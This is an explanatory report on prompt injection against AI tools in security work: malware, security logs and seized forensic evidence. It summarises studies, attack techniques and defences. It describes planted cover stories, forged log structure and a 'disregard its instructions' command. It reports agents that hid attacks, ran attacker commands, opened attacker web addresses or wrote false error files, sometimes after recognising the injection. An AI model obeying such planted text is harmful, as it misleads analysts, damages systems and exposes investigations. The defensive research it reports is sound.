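Badly designed software could mistake a model's refusal for a finding that a file is harmless. A program that blocks a file only when the model answers "malicious" will let the file through if the model refuses, crashes or gives an answer that the program cannot read. In Cloudflare's test, some of the most advanced models returned garbled text or refusals after reading a thousand or more notices. The agents in the study by Tsegai and colleagues made a mistake like that program's when they closed alerts because a search had returned nothing.

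The safer rule is to escalate any file that the model fails to analyse. GuardBreaker's comment would then backfire, because the script would go to someone who could read the rest of it. This rule takes little effort to adopt and doesn't depend on recognising specific text.

Reviewing files that an AI model refuses to analyze takes analysts time. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that*, a 2026 newsletter, says software should flag refusals for a person but warns that the delay may give an intruder long enough to finish. Refusals also happen without an attack. When Cisco Talos evaluated 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings for security work, higher settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked answers. An attacker could add to the analysts' workload by putting text that triggers refusals in thousands of harmless files. Sending refused files to a sandbox or a different model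 first would reduce the number that people have to read.

Cisco Talos also wants security teams to control their own safeguards so they can relax them for authorised work. This would probably stop many refusals, but it wouldn't help against fake system failures or false stories, because those don't rely on safeguards.

### Removing the text or testing without it

Comments do not affect what a script does, so a defender can delete them before giving the file to the model. Cloudflare recommends this, but Thornton recommends against it because comments also help models analyze legitimate code. In Thornton's study, deleting comments lowered DeepSeek Chat's detection rate from 93% to 89%, although two of the other models did slightly better without them.

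Thornton had the model analyse the code twice, once with comments and once without, and counted a flaw if either review found it. This raised overall detection to 96.1%. A difference between the two verdicts also suggests that the comments are affecting the model's judgement. Giving the model the results of a conventional code scanner worked slightly better, at 96.9%, and required only one review.

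Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that telling a detector to distrust comments gave limited protection against their persistent attacker. Two other methods helped much more. One analysed the code without comments in a separate request, then gave the result to the detector. The other used a second model to remove only the comments that nobody could verify from the code.

These methods suit scripts and source code, where the rules of the programming language define exactly what is a comment. But Gaslight's messages and the command in Check Point's sample are stored as data in compiled programs. A defender who removed all text stored this way would also lose the internet addresses and commands that often reveal what malware does.

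### Comparing claims with behaviour

A sandbox is an isolated computer on which analysts run a suspicious program and record what it does. Planted text can't change this record if the program never uses that text. The text in FRUITSHELL describes it as a prime number generator, but in a sandbox it would try to connect to an attacker's computer. That would expose it as malware and show that its author had lied. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) likewise says that conventional detection based on a program's code and behaviour still works against Hades.

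Malware authors have tried to defeat sandboxes for much longer than they have tried to defeat language models, and many programs do both. Check Point's sample tested for a sandbox in several ways. Gaslight's operator must supply settings when the program starts, including the account through which it receives commands. The file did not contain these settings, and running it in a sandbox without them would probably reveal very little. Suspicious behavior in a sandbox is therefore strong evidence that a program is harmful, but the absence of such behavior is only weak evidence that it is harmless.

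Malware can also reach the model through the sandbox's record. A running program can create files and messages containing any text its author chooses, so a language model that summarises the record may read instructions in it, as it might in a security log.

### Is planted text always detectable?

Fetterman argues that planted text must always be plain text and is therefore always detectable. Cisco Talos uses this idea to find malware. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a free toolkit that searches information about files, including their readable text, without downloading or running them. One of its filters looks for text addressed to AI analysis systems. Ordinary programs have little reason to contain text assuring an AI that they are harmless, so such text is a good reason to examine a file more closely. A search for FRUITSHELL's exact comment would have found all nine scripts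 that copied it.

A model can respond to text planted in malware only if it receives the text in a form it can understand, so a defender who saves everything sent to the model will have the planted text. However, the text might not be readable in the original file. If the analysis software unpacks or decodes a program before passing it to the model, an attacker can hide the text in the encoded part. Defenders therefore have to search both the original file and what the model receives.

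The second half is much weaker, because text can be readable without being recognisable as an attack. The false stories in the study by Choi and colleagues were in plain text, but they resembled ordinary product information and gave the model no commands. A filter for messages to AI systems would probably miss them. The 84 samples can't settle this, because Cisco Talos searches for such messages and would be less likely to find malware with subtler text.

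A search can also flag harmless files. Some legitimate programs contain instructions for AI systems because they use AI, and Cloudflare warns against misclassifying them. The blogger at danq.me wondered whether authors could use forbidden text to keep AI systems away from their writing. If that became common, such text would be a less reliable sign of malware.

To catch a believable false story, a defender has to check whether its claims are true. Choi and colleagues told the model to verify what it read, which roughly halved the number of malicious programs it called harmless, but it still called 42.9% of them harmless. They recommend separating facts that the analysis software has verified from claims that the file's author could have written. One such fact is whether the security company that a program claims to come from actually signed it.

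## Instructions hidden in security logs, 2026

An intruder can put text in a company's security logs just by sending its server a request, whereas a malware author has to get a file to someone before a model will read the text inside it. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers planted text in logs and measured how often a language model hid an attack, falsified a summary, or tried to run a command for the attacker. The rates ranged from 0% to more than 90%.

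### Why logs contain an attacker's words

When a browser requests a web page, it sends the page's address and a short description of itself, called the user agent. The web server normally writes both into its log unchanged. A login service does the same with attempted usernames, even those that don't exist. Investigators want logs to work this way because a strange web address may be the only trace of an attempted break-in, and altering it would weaken the evidence.

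*Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a post by a consultant at the security company LevelBlue, shows that an attacker can plant instructions in security logs without an account. The consultant put instructions in the user agent of a web request and in the username of a failed login to SSH, a remote-access service. When a language model summarised the logs, it followed the instructions and replaced the attacker's network address with a false one.

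In the third demonstration, the consultant hid instructions in failed Windows logins. The documentation the consultant found limited usernames to 20 characters, but when the consultant sent 120 characters as the username and another 120 as the domain, Windows recorded all 240. The consultant used this text to instruct the model to name a payroll computer as the source of the login and not to mention the change. The model did both, which could lead an analyst to investigate the payroll computer while the real attack continued elsewhere.

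LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, a later post, identifies the vendor as Microsoft. Microsoft's security response centre decided that the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. LevelBlue had asked about the length of the two fields, not about a failure in a Microsoft AI product, and a strict length limit would also cut off evidence. The posts don't name the models, and they show one successful output for each example, so they establish that the attack can work but not how often. The original log still contained the true address beside the planted text, so anyone who opened it could have seen both.

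Planted text doesn't always reach a model, because the software that collects logs may shorten or drop fields. In much of the research, experimenters bypass collection by giving the poisoned entry straight to the model. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive collection into a working company's SIEM, then tested whether text in each one could steer the agents that use the SIEM. The poster's abstract gives no success rates.

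### Pandey and Bhujang's experiment

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, compared kinds of planted text. They assumed an attacker who could send traffic to a public server and knew that a language model would process the logs, but had no account and did not know the model's instructions. They generated 200 log entries for each condition, 120 of them malicious, from templates of common attacks such as password guessing and malicious database commands. They then added text to one attacker-controlled field in each malicious entry. The model was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that was already old by 2026.

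They tried four kinds of text:

- A direct command told the model to disregard its instructions and call the entry benign.
- False authority was a claim that someone on the security team had already approved the entry.
- Forged structure imitated the end of the log, followed by a finished verdict.
- A disguised command had a prefix that made it look like encoded data.

Pandey and Bhujang had the model classify an entry, summarise it, and recommend a response. They ran each task without a defence and with each of three defences. In the first, they marked each field with tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. In the second, they added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases before the model received them. In the third, they kept the marking, removed the filter, and forced the model's answer into a fixed label or sentence.

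The table gives the percentage of malicious entries for which the attack worked. It leaves out the disguised command, which never worked.

| Task | Planted text | No defence | Marking | Marking and filter | Marking and restricted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Direct command | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Classify | False authority | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Classify | Forged structure | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
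| Summarise | Direct command | 7 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Summarise | False authority | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Summarise | Forged structure | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
| Recommend a response | Direct command | 9 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Recommend a response | False authority | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
| Recommend a response | Forged structure | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |

Direct commands never got a malicious entry classified as benign. By contrast, a simple simulated analyst that Pandey and Bhujang built and calibrated on earlier publications predicted that direct commands would succeed 92% of the time when there was no defence.

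Forged structure swayed 96% of undefended summaries, but none of those summaries contained an explicit benign label. They omitted the attack, downplayed it, or concluded that no action was needed. A monitoring program that searched summaries for wrong labels would therefore have missed nearly all of these failures.

gpt-4o-mini probably made these errors because it was misled. The disguised command had no effect in any of its 12 conditions, which suggests that the model seldom misjudged such obvious attacks on its own.

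The attacks' average success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 17.3% with marking, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with restricted output. Excluding the disguised command, the fall is from about 35% to 16%. An attacker would also choose the text that works best, which fooled the model on 33% of classifications and 38% of summaries even with restricted output.

Restricted output did worse than marking alone against false authority in classification, at 33% compared with 15%. The restriction applies only after the model has processed the entry, when the claim of approval has already changed how the model weighs the evidence. It prevents the model from writing an unexpected sentence but still permits "benign", the answer the attacker wants. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that having to choose from a few labels then pushes more doubtful cases towards benign. That would explain the increase,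 though they did not test it separately.

### Five verdicts or one summary

Suppose an intrusion has five steps, each of which leaves one log entry, and the attacker adds a false claim of authority to all five. If an undefended model classifies the entries separately and the results are independent, the chance of hiding the whole intrusion is 0.68⁵, or about 15%. With marking, the chance falls to 0.15⁵, or about 1 in 13,000. If the model flags even one step, that may be enough to start an investigation.

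If a model summarizes the whole intrusion at once, one successful piece of planted text could hide all five steps. The 96% figure does not directly measure this risk, because gpt-4o-mini processed one entry at a time. When a model summarizes many entries together, the other entries might contradict the planted text.

The 15% figure is probably too low, because the five results would not be independent. The same model would receive the same claim under the same instructions, so if it accepted the claim once, it would be more likely to accept it again. If it accepted the claim either all five times or never, the chance of hiding everything would be 68%. But an intruder can't always write in every relevant record. For example, the operating system supplies many of the details in a record of a new process.

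Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes 2,250 runs in which five small open models summarised security logs. A search program first selected the entries that seemed relevant to the analyst's question and passed them to the model. Text planted in the logs was meant to make the model give an attacker's email address as the incident contact in its summary, and this worked in 16.1% of runs.

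The attack succeeded 60.4% of the time when one of ten log entries was poisoned. With 50 entries it never succeeded, although the poisoned entry reached the model every time. It also never succeeded with 100 entries, but the search program never selected the poisoned entry in that test, so the result doesn't show whether the models could resist it.

Adding more logs is not a dependable defence, because analysts often narrow a search to a few suspicious entries. Qwen 2.5 7B had an average breach rate of 26.4% and Phi-3 Mini only 2.4%, but this difference is hard to interpret because a model can have a low breach rate simply by being bad at following any instructions.

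### Larger tests and newer models

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) report much higher success rates in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. They tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which were adversarial. The planted text was meant to conceal activity, create false alarms, extract information, or take over the output. The average success rate was 83.4%, and the highest was 88.2%.

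Karanjai and colleagues also split the planted text across several log entries. A filter that checks one entry at a time finds only harmless-looking fragments, but a model that processes the entries together can combine them. The split attack succeeded 76.4% of the time. Combining input filtering, stronger model instructions and output checks reduced the attack's success rate by about nine tenths, to 8.4%.

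In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) found that fixed commands had almost no effect on two Google models. Canale simulated a large company with 35 kinds of logs and had each model decide whether to close alerts built from many events. The planted commands caused Gemini 3.1 flash-lite to close the alert for one attack it would otherwise have kept open. They did not cause Gemini 4 to close any.

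Canale then used another language model as an attacker. It wrote text for fields that an intruder could control in practice, was told only whether the alert had closed, and tried again. Flash-lite had left 27 attacks open, and the attacker got it to close 22% of them on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Against Gemini 4, the attacker succeeded on 17% of 24 attacks on the first attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that figure.

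The planted texts that worked were cover stories, such as a claim that the operations team had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair. Like the false product descriptions that Choi and colleagues added to malware, they contained no command that a filter could easily recognise. The models also closed some attacks without any planted text (19 of 46 for flash-lite and 4 of 28 for Gemini 4), so an intruder whose activity looks routine may not need to write anything.

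The three sets of results are hard to compare because their definitions of success differ. Canale counted only closed alerts, while Karanjai and colleagues also counted leaked information and false alarms. Canale's models also had more information than a single log entry, including up to 25 related events and details about the people and devices involved.

### When the tool can act

A misleading summary does damage only if someone believes it, but a misled agent with permission to change systems can do damage directly. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested this risk with agents that diagnose faults in cloud services, using eight models that could read logs and run commands. Shah planted a command in each of 32 realistic error reports and log entries, and gave each one to each model five times. The test software intercepted the commands, so none took effect.

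The first two results columns show how often a model tried to run the planted command exactly as written, first when it was allowed to fix problems and then when it was told to report without executing any fixes. The last two columns also come from the runs in which the model was allowed to fix problems.

| Model | Planted command, with permission | Planted command, told only to report | Any dangerous command | Model noticed the injection |
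|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 72% |

The texts that worked looked like repair instructions and cited invented company procedures. GPT-4o resisted one obvious command in all five trials but followed a command with a fake procedure number in all five. Six of the eight models tried to run planted commands that would have let an attacker execute code on the company's systems. Both Claude models refused every command of this kind.

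Sometimes a model noticed an injection and still did something dangerous. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a suspicious command, removed the attacker's web address, and tried to run the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

The rates in the column for any dangerous command should be compared with those on harmless logs. Claude Opus 4.6 tried a dangerous command in 18% of trials on harmless logs and 15.6% on poisoned logs, so the result is not evidence that planted text made it more dangerous overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried none on harmless logs, so its 19.4% rate on poisoned logs probably reflects the planted text. Llama 3.3 70B tried a dangerous command in 44% of trials on harmless logs and would be a poor choice for this job even without an attacker.

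*OpenSec* (2026), a test of agents that respond to security incidents, also found too little restraint. Each model handled 40 simulated incidents containing adversarial evidence. GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong containment action in 82.5% of them, Gemini 3 in 57.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 45%. These figures count every wrong action, whether or not planted text caused it. When the models acted, they identified the real threat but often also acted against something harmless. They looked up trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 43% of their containment actions.

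Nguyen demonstrated the attack on a working detection system in which a language model could change firewall rules. When the system had no defence, text planted in its logs caused a harmful action in three of eight scenarios. In one, the system blocked the company's own network gateway, the device that connects the company's network to others. An attacker could therefore cause an outage by generating activity for the system to log. The demonstration covered one model in one installation, so it doesn't show how often other systems would fail.

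### Marking and filtering

Marking separates instructions from data more clearly, but the model can still follow instructions in the data. The tags are also text, so an attacker can imitate them. In Pandey and Bhujang's test of classification, marking made false authority much less successful but had no effect on forged structure. In summarization, 75% of summaries still went wrong with marking.

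Filters remove suspicious text before the model receives it. Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues built one into Wazuh, a SIEM (*Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, 2026). It uses fixed rules to limit the length of log text, detect known attack phrases and encodings, and move any suspicious passage into a separate field. This preserves the passage for investigators, which matters because an attempt to mislead the model is itself evidence of an attack.

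A second layer uses a language model to check whether the alert contains an injection, then verifies that the model's answer names an action from an approved list. Gazani and colleagues added this layer to catch attacks whose wording the fixed rules miss. The fixed rules, in turn, keep overlong text from overwhelming the model. However, the checking model has to process the same hostile text as the model it protects.

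In Shah's test, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and an open classifier from Protect AI each detected one of the 32 poisoned entries, and Google's Model Armor detected none. Amazon's filter did not inspect the material that agents retrieved with their tools. The filters did recognise the same planted text when it appeared without the surrounding log format. According to Shah, timestamps, service names and error messages make a command look like normal operational text.

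Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google, which replied that its reward programme did not cover bypasses of its AI guardrails. A company that buys such a filter should therefore test it on its own logs.

Filtering can also have side effects. With Pandey and Bhujang's filter, direct commands made 15% of summaries misleading, compared with 5% with marking alone. This may be because the filter sometimes removed evidence of the attack along with the command, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

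### What adaptive attackers did to these defences

Most of these tests used prewritten text, but a real attacker can revise the text after it fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who did this. The automated attacks repeatedly proposed a text, tried it on the protected model, scored the result, and used the score to write a better text. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

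The automated attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against two defences based on wording, one that marked the trusted text and one that repeated the user's request after the untrusted data. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the same defences. The automated attack also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three filters, including Model Armor, and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the automated attack.

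MELON, another of the defences, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by an unrelated one. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the call must have come from the data, so MELON flags an injection. An attacker who did not know about MELON still succeeded 76% of the time. The success rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew about it and wrote instructions that applied only in the first run.

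Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers considerable help, including the filters' confidence scores. Someone sending requests to a company's web server usually can't see how its triage model responds, but an attacker with a private copy of the product could practise on it first. Canale's attacker made progress against flash-lite with only the verdict and a few attempts.

Models have improved since then. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that attacks written by people for a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The high rates for gpt-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B are therefore not reliable estimates for the best current models.

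But Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind also built a stronger attacker, made up of teams of agents that write candidate texts, share notes, and build on one another's best attempts. In 100 scenarios, the attacker had to make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's request, with exactly the right details. The strongest versions could reliably do this even to models that had seemed robust in public tests. All the models were easier to fool when the attacker used a more capable model. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, were especially vulnerable.

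The attacker's goals were mostly harmless, such as recording a health measurement during a task about booking a tutor. The Gemini models also ran without Google's additional protections, so the test may overstate the risk to a finished product. It is still relevant to security logs because closing an alert is also a routine action, and a model that has learned to refuse obviously harmful requests may not refuse to do it.

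### Separating the model that reads from the one that acts

Another approach is to assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and to limit what the model can do when that happens. CaMeL, a design described in wal.sh's *Tainted Data in LLM Pipelines*, uses a privileged model to plan the work and a quarantined model, which has no tools, to process untrusted data.

Suppose an analyst asks the system to block the address behind a series of failed logins. The privileged model turns the request into a short program that finds the logins, extracts the address and blocks it. The quarantined model reads the log and returns an address. If the log contains a command to delete files, that command can't add a step to the program. The software that runs the program also tracks where each value came from, so it can keep untrusted values out of sensitive actions.

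The quarantined model can still return the wrong address, as the models in LevelBlue's demonstrations did. Nguyen's defence therefore requires every detail of a privileged action to come from a trusted, parser-extracted field, never from the model's reasoning. This reduced successful attacks from three in eight scenarios to none. Eight scenarios are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate, but rewording the hostile text should not get around the rule, because the rule doesn't depend on recognising that text.

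A correctly extracted address can also mislead, because an attacker may be able to forge the source of some traffic. Addington proposes Agent-Lock, which cleans the log fields and then checks each planned action against the company's records of its equipment, accounts and approved changes. It also requires monitoring and login systems to remain reachable. Such a check should stop a system from blocking its own gateway, even if the gateway's address appears in a trusted field.

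Separation suits a fixed task better than an open-ended investigation, where the contents of one log determine what to look for next. Shah recommends simpler limits for agents that run such investigations. An agent that only diagnoses faults should have read-only tools, and a person should approve any change to a system. A program outside the model can enforce these limits by allowing read commands, holding changes for approval, and blocking commands that alter permissions.

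The same principle can protect triage, where the harmful action is closing an alert. In Canale's full system, fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 could close others only if it reported at least 90% confidence. Across three simulations, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks. Of those, 102 would have reached analysts regardless of the model's output, and the other 25 depended on the model but also reached them. The system also reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

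An adaptive attacker then tried to hide seven of the attacks but hid none. Gemini 4 twice closed the targeted alert, but another alert from the same intrusion remained each time. The protection was still incomplete, because in three further simulations without planted text, the model hid four of the 23 attacks that depended on it. The system detected 88% of the attack types for which Canale had tuned the rules, but only 17% of the types held back for testing. Limiting the model's authority cannot help when an attack produces no alert.

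### Evidence for a benign verdict

Pandey and Bhujang also recommend that a model cite the specific fields that support a benign verdict. They did not test this rule, but it would let other software check the evidence. If the only support for closing an alert is a claim of approval in the user agent, the software can reject the verdict because the sender wrote that field. If the model cites a repair ticket, the software can look it up in the company's own system and check that it covers the right computer and time.

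Requiring a model to cite its evidence is not enough. Canale's models had to list the events they relied on, and they cited only events that were in the evidence, but they still closed alerts for real attacks. The cover stories were in the logs, so checking that the cited text exists would not have caught them. The software needs a record of who could have written each field, and many SIEMs would need extra work to provide it. It also needs a rule for alerts with no trustworthy evidence either way. Sending them all to analysts is the safest choice, but it takes up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

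## AI agents that read seized evidence, 2026

An intruder can usually plant text in only a few fields of a company's logs, but a suspect who expects the police to seize a laptop can plant it almost anywhere on the machine, which an examiner then has to study closely. Examiners can now connect language models directly to their forensic software, and in 2026 several researchers tested what planted text could make those models report or do.

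### How a model connects to forensic software

Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to call other programs. Cyber Triage's *Intro to MCP Servers for DFIR and SOC Investigations Using AI* explains that an MCP server offers "tools", which are functions that return data or carry out actions. The server exchanges messages in JSON, a text format that uses brackets and quotation marks to mark the start and end of each item. The examiner types questions into a separate program, the client, which passes them to the model.

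Autopsy, the free forensic suite, added an MCP server in version 4.23.0. If an examiner asks which USB devices were plugged into a laptop, for example, the model chooses a tool and the client sends the request to Autopsy. Autopsy searches the open case and returns the results as text. The model then makes another request or answers the question.

Autopsy's *MCP (Claude Desktop) Integration* states that the model can read the case but cannot change it, and that Autopsy accepts connections only from the same computer. Claude Desktop, the manual's example client, asks the examiner's permission to use each tool and, by default, sends data to Anthropic's servers. The release announcement leaves it to users, through their prompts, to make sure the AI confirms its answers.

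Velociraptor, another free program, collects files, memory and other records from many running computers at once. Its client on each computer usually has full system rights, so Velociraptor (2020) equates its administrators with those of a company's whole Windows network. An agent with an administrator's account can therefore do far more damage than one connected to Autopsy. Commercial products are adding AI too. Forensic Focus' *Agentic AI For Digital Investigations* (2026) introduces Cellebrite's Genesis, which answers investigators' questions about evidence and decodes raw databases.

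Breitinger and colleagues distinguish four roles that a model may have in an investigation, in order of increasing autonomy:

- As a translator, it turns the examiner's request into a command for an existing tool and may relay the output.
- As a sorter, it filters or summarises large amounts of material, such as chat logs.
- As an interpreter, it works out what the material means, for example by describing a picture or reconstructing the order of events.
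- As an agent, it plans and carries out an analysis of several steps with little supervision.

The harm an attack can do depends more on the model's permissions than on its role. An attack can make a read-only model give a wrong answer. If the model can also write files or use the network, the attack can affect the examiner's computer too. The original evidence should be safe in either case, because the model works on a copy.

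### Five techniques

Breitinger and colleagues classify attacks by what an adversary could do to a piece of evidence at each step of an investigation.

1. **Destruction** removes the evidence before anyone examines it. The suspect may delete it, or set the device to erase itself after several failed attempts to unlock it.
2. **Hiding** leaves the evidence in place but keeps a reader from finding it. Hiding something from a person may require encryption, while a picture of a written page is enough to hide the words from a model that accepts only text.
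3. **Obstruction** keeps a reader from processing everything it finds. A damaged file may crash a parser, and a very large collection may not fit in a model's context window.
4. **Modification** gives a reader false or misleading content, such as an altered timestamp or an invented chat. The content may also be genuine, like a real receipt that someone plants to support a false alibi.
5. **Injection** uses content to take control of a reader. It includes instructions that a model follows and files that exploit a parser, as Signal's did with Cellebrite's software.

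The first four techniques and parser exploits are much older than language models. The copied header in Olympic Destroyer, for example, was a case of modification. Only prompt injection requires a tool that can treat text in the evidence as instructions.

The same planted content can belong to different categories depending on who reads it. For example, a suspect might add white text to a white PDF page, telling an AI agent that the file is irrelevant. This is injection for an agent that reads the extracted text and obeys it, but hiding for an examiner who opens the PDF and sees a blank space. If the examiner did see the text, it would count as modification, because it would be a false claim to check.

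These labels are useful because the problems they name need different defences. Displaying the extracted text would show the examiner the sentence but would not stop the model from following it. Telling the model to ignore instructions in evidence might prevent that, but the examiner could still miss the sentence.

Breitinger and colleagues describe each attack by its objective, its technique, where the content is placed and how the attacker conceals it. Most of the objectives come from older anti-forensics, such as suppressing true evidence or discrediting a tool. They add one new objective, which is to make the examiner's own system act after the seizure, such as by sending out case data or alerting the suspect.

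### Who sees what

A perception gap exists when content concealed in a particular place and in a particular way is more visible to some readers than to others. Content is visible if the reader notices it in routine work, hidden if the reader processes it but cannot recognise the problem from that alone, and unreachable if the reader cannot examine it at all.

The table shows how Breitinger and colleagues rate eight combinations. They assume that the tools extract text and metadata but do not recognise words in pictures, and that the examiner views documents normally without opening the metadata.

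| Place | Concealment | Tools | Examiner | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text file | None | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| PDF text | White on white | Visible | Hidden | Visible |
| Photo metadata | Not displayed with the photo | Visible | Hidden | Visible if extracted as text, otherwise unreachable |
| File name | None | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Picture | Words stored as an image | Unreachable | Visible | Visible if the model accepts images, otherwise unreachable |
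| Words in a picture | Low contrast | Unreachable | Hidden | Visible |
| Text file | Look-alike letters from other alphabets | Unreachable | Hidden | Visible, or hidden if software first converts the letters |
| Picture | Tiny changes to the pixels | Unreachable | Hidden | Hidden |

These ratings come from reasoning about a typical setup, not from an experiment. The rating for low-contrast words presumably assumes a model that accepts images, although the stated baseline is a text-only model. A different setup would change some entries. For example, an examiner who reads the text Autopsy extracts from a PDF will see the white sentence.

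The white-on-white PDF is especially useful to an attacker because the model reads an instruction that the person supervising it cannot see on the displayed page. The examiner needs a tool that reveals the text, or separate evidence that contradicts the model's answer.

Conversely, the model may be unable to detect the truth when the examiner could easily see it. This gap made the rhinoceros attack possible.

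### Three demonstrations

Breitinger and colleagues tested three attacks on a model connected to Autopsy through 18 read-only tools. They ran the model on their own computer using LM Studio. Each attack used ordinary, unconcealed text files on a disk image. The researchers assumed that the suspect expected an AI agent to read the disk, and that the examiner would review the agent's answer without studying the underlying data in depth.

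The first attack used the triceratops note, which was made to look like the output of an automated picture classifier. The model's answer mentioned the note, so a careful examiner would have had a reason to open the photographs. The model could accept images, but its connection to Autopsy supplied only text.

When the researchers gave the model a tool that returned the actual pictures, the result reversed, and the model reported that the note contradicted the pictures. This fix worked on only one of the two models they tested. Access to the right evidence can therefore help, but a model may still give more weight to a false description.

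The second attack put a false error report on the examiner's workstation. The planted note claimed that a fault had occurred while someone was copying the disk, and that the agent had to record this before reporting any findings. The note did not name a folder, because a suspect can't know which ones an examiner's agent can use. The model listed the folders available to it, chose one and wrote a file there warning that all data from the disk was highly unreliable.

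An examiner could challenge the false error by checking the copy's hash. But the file might still cause trouble if a defence lawyer later found it in the case folder, since it would look like the laboratory's own record.

In the third attack, a note claimed that the case was part of a quality-assurance programme and that the agent had to open a web address before giving its final answer. The model opened the address, and the request reached the researchers' server. In a real case, a suspect could learn from such a request that an examination was under way, perhaps in time for an accomplice to destroy other evidence.

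The model's written reasoning includes the possibility that the note was an attack, but the model still complied. Shah similarly found that Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a command in a log as suspicious, then tried to run part of it. A safeguard that depends on the model recognising an attack is not enough if the model can recognise the attack and still comply.

### How far the demonstrations go

Each attack's reported result comes from a single run with Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, so there is no success rate. In broader testing, all three attacks also worked on the larger Gemma 4 26B. The photograph attack worked on Ministral 3 8B, and the other two worked on Qwen 3.8 27B and gpt-oss-20b. All of these models are small enough to run on a well-equipped workstation. The researchers did not test large commercial models.

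An attack succeeded only if the model found the note, read it and followed it. Attacks often failed because the model listed files without opening them or never found the note on a full Windows disk. The attacks fooled larger models less often. Breitinger and colleagues suggest that the attacks work best on models capable enough to find the note but not capable enough to recognise the deception.

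The second and third attacks also worked only if the examiner attached extra tools and approved their use. An examiner might plausibly add a tool for writing files, since Autopsy gives the agent no way to save its notes. Network access is less likely, because laboratories often keep examination computers offline.

A much larger test in another field also found that smaller models were easier to fool. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports about 40,000 trials in which models graded papers, most of them containing planted requests for full marks. The requests raised scores by nearly 20 percentage points on average for GPT-4o mini, but by only 2.6 points for three more capable models.

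However, those three models mentioned the planted request in only 1.4% of trials. This omission probably matters more in forensics than in grading, because a planted instruction on a seized laptop is itself evidence that somebody tried to interfere with the investigation. An examiner who relies on a resistant model may get the right answer and never learn about the attempt. A separate search for text addressed to AI systems, like the one Cisco Talos uses for malware, could find some of these instructions.

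### Nakajima's test with Velociraptor

*The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima's talk at the security conference Black Hat Asia, tested agents connected to Velociraptor. An agent investigated a compromised Windows computer on which the attacker had created a scheduled task, an instruction to run a program at a set time. Malware often uses scheduled tasks to restart itself, so investigators routinely collect them.

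Nakajima put the planted text in the task's settings. It began with brackets that imitated the end of the JSON item containing the task, followed by what looked like a new message from a security administrator. A correct JSON parser treats brackets inside a string as ordinary characters. But *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) explains that a language model interprets the structure by probability, so it may accept an imitation boundary even if the brackets are not quite right. The paper calls this "probabilistic delimiter injection".

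In some demonstrations, the agent hid the malicious task and reported no threat. In another, it flagged a legitimate Microsoft Edge update task as malicious and invented reasons. In the most serious, it used Velociraptor to run commands for the attacker, spread to a Linux computer, or send data to an outside service. According to the talk summary, Black Hat's *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (2026), the risk arises whenever forensic tools are connected to autonomous agents and is not specific to Velociraptor.

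Nakajima measured only the attack that hid the malicious task. Four models each received four versions of the analyst's request, with 50 trials for each combination. One version set out the steps and required an answer in a fixed JSON format. The other three were progressively more casual, ending with a request to take a quick look and reply in a sentence.

| Analyst's request | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B |
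|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 10% | 44% | 34% | 100% |
| Brief review | 34% | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| Casual request | 0% | 88% | 74% | 98% |

The attack succeeded in 6 of 200 trials (3%) with the fixed format and in 375 of 600 (62.5%) with the other three requests. Qwen3-235B went from resisting every attack to resisting none, although the planted text targeted the same kind of investigation. A buyer can therefore learn little about how safe a product is from the model's name alone.

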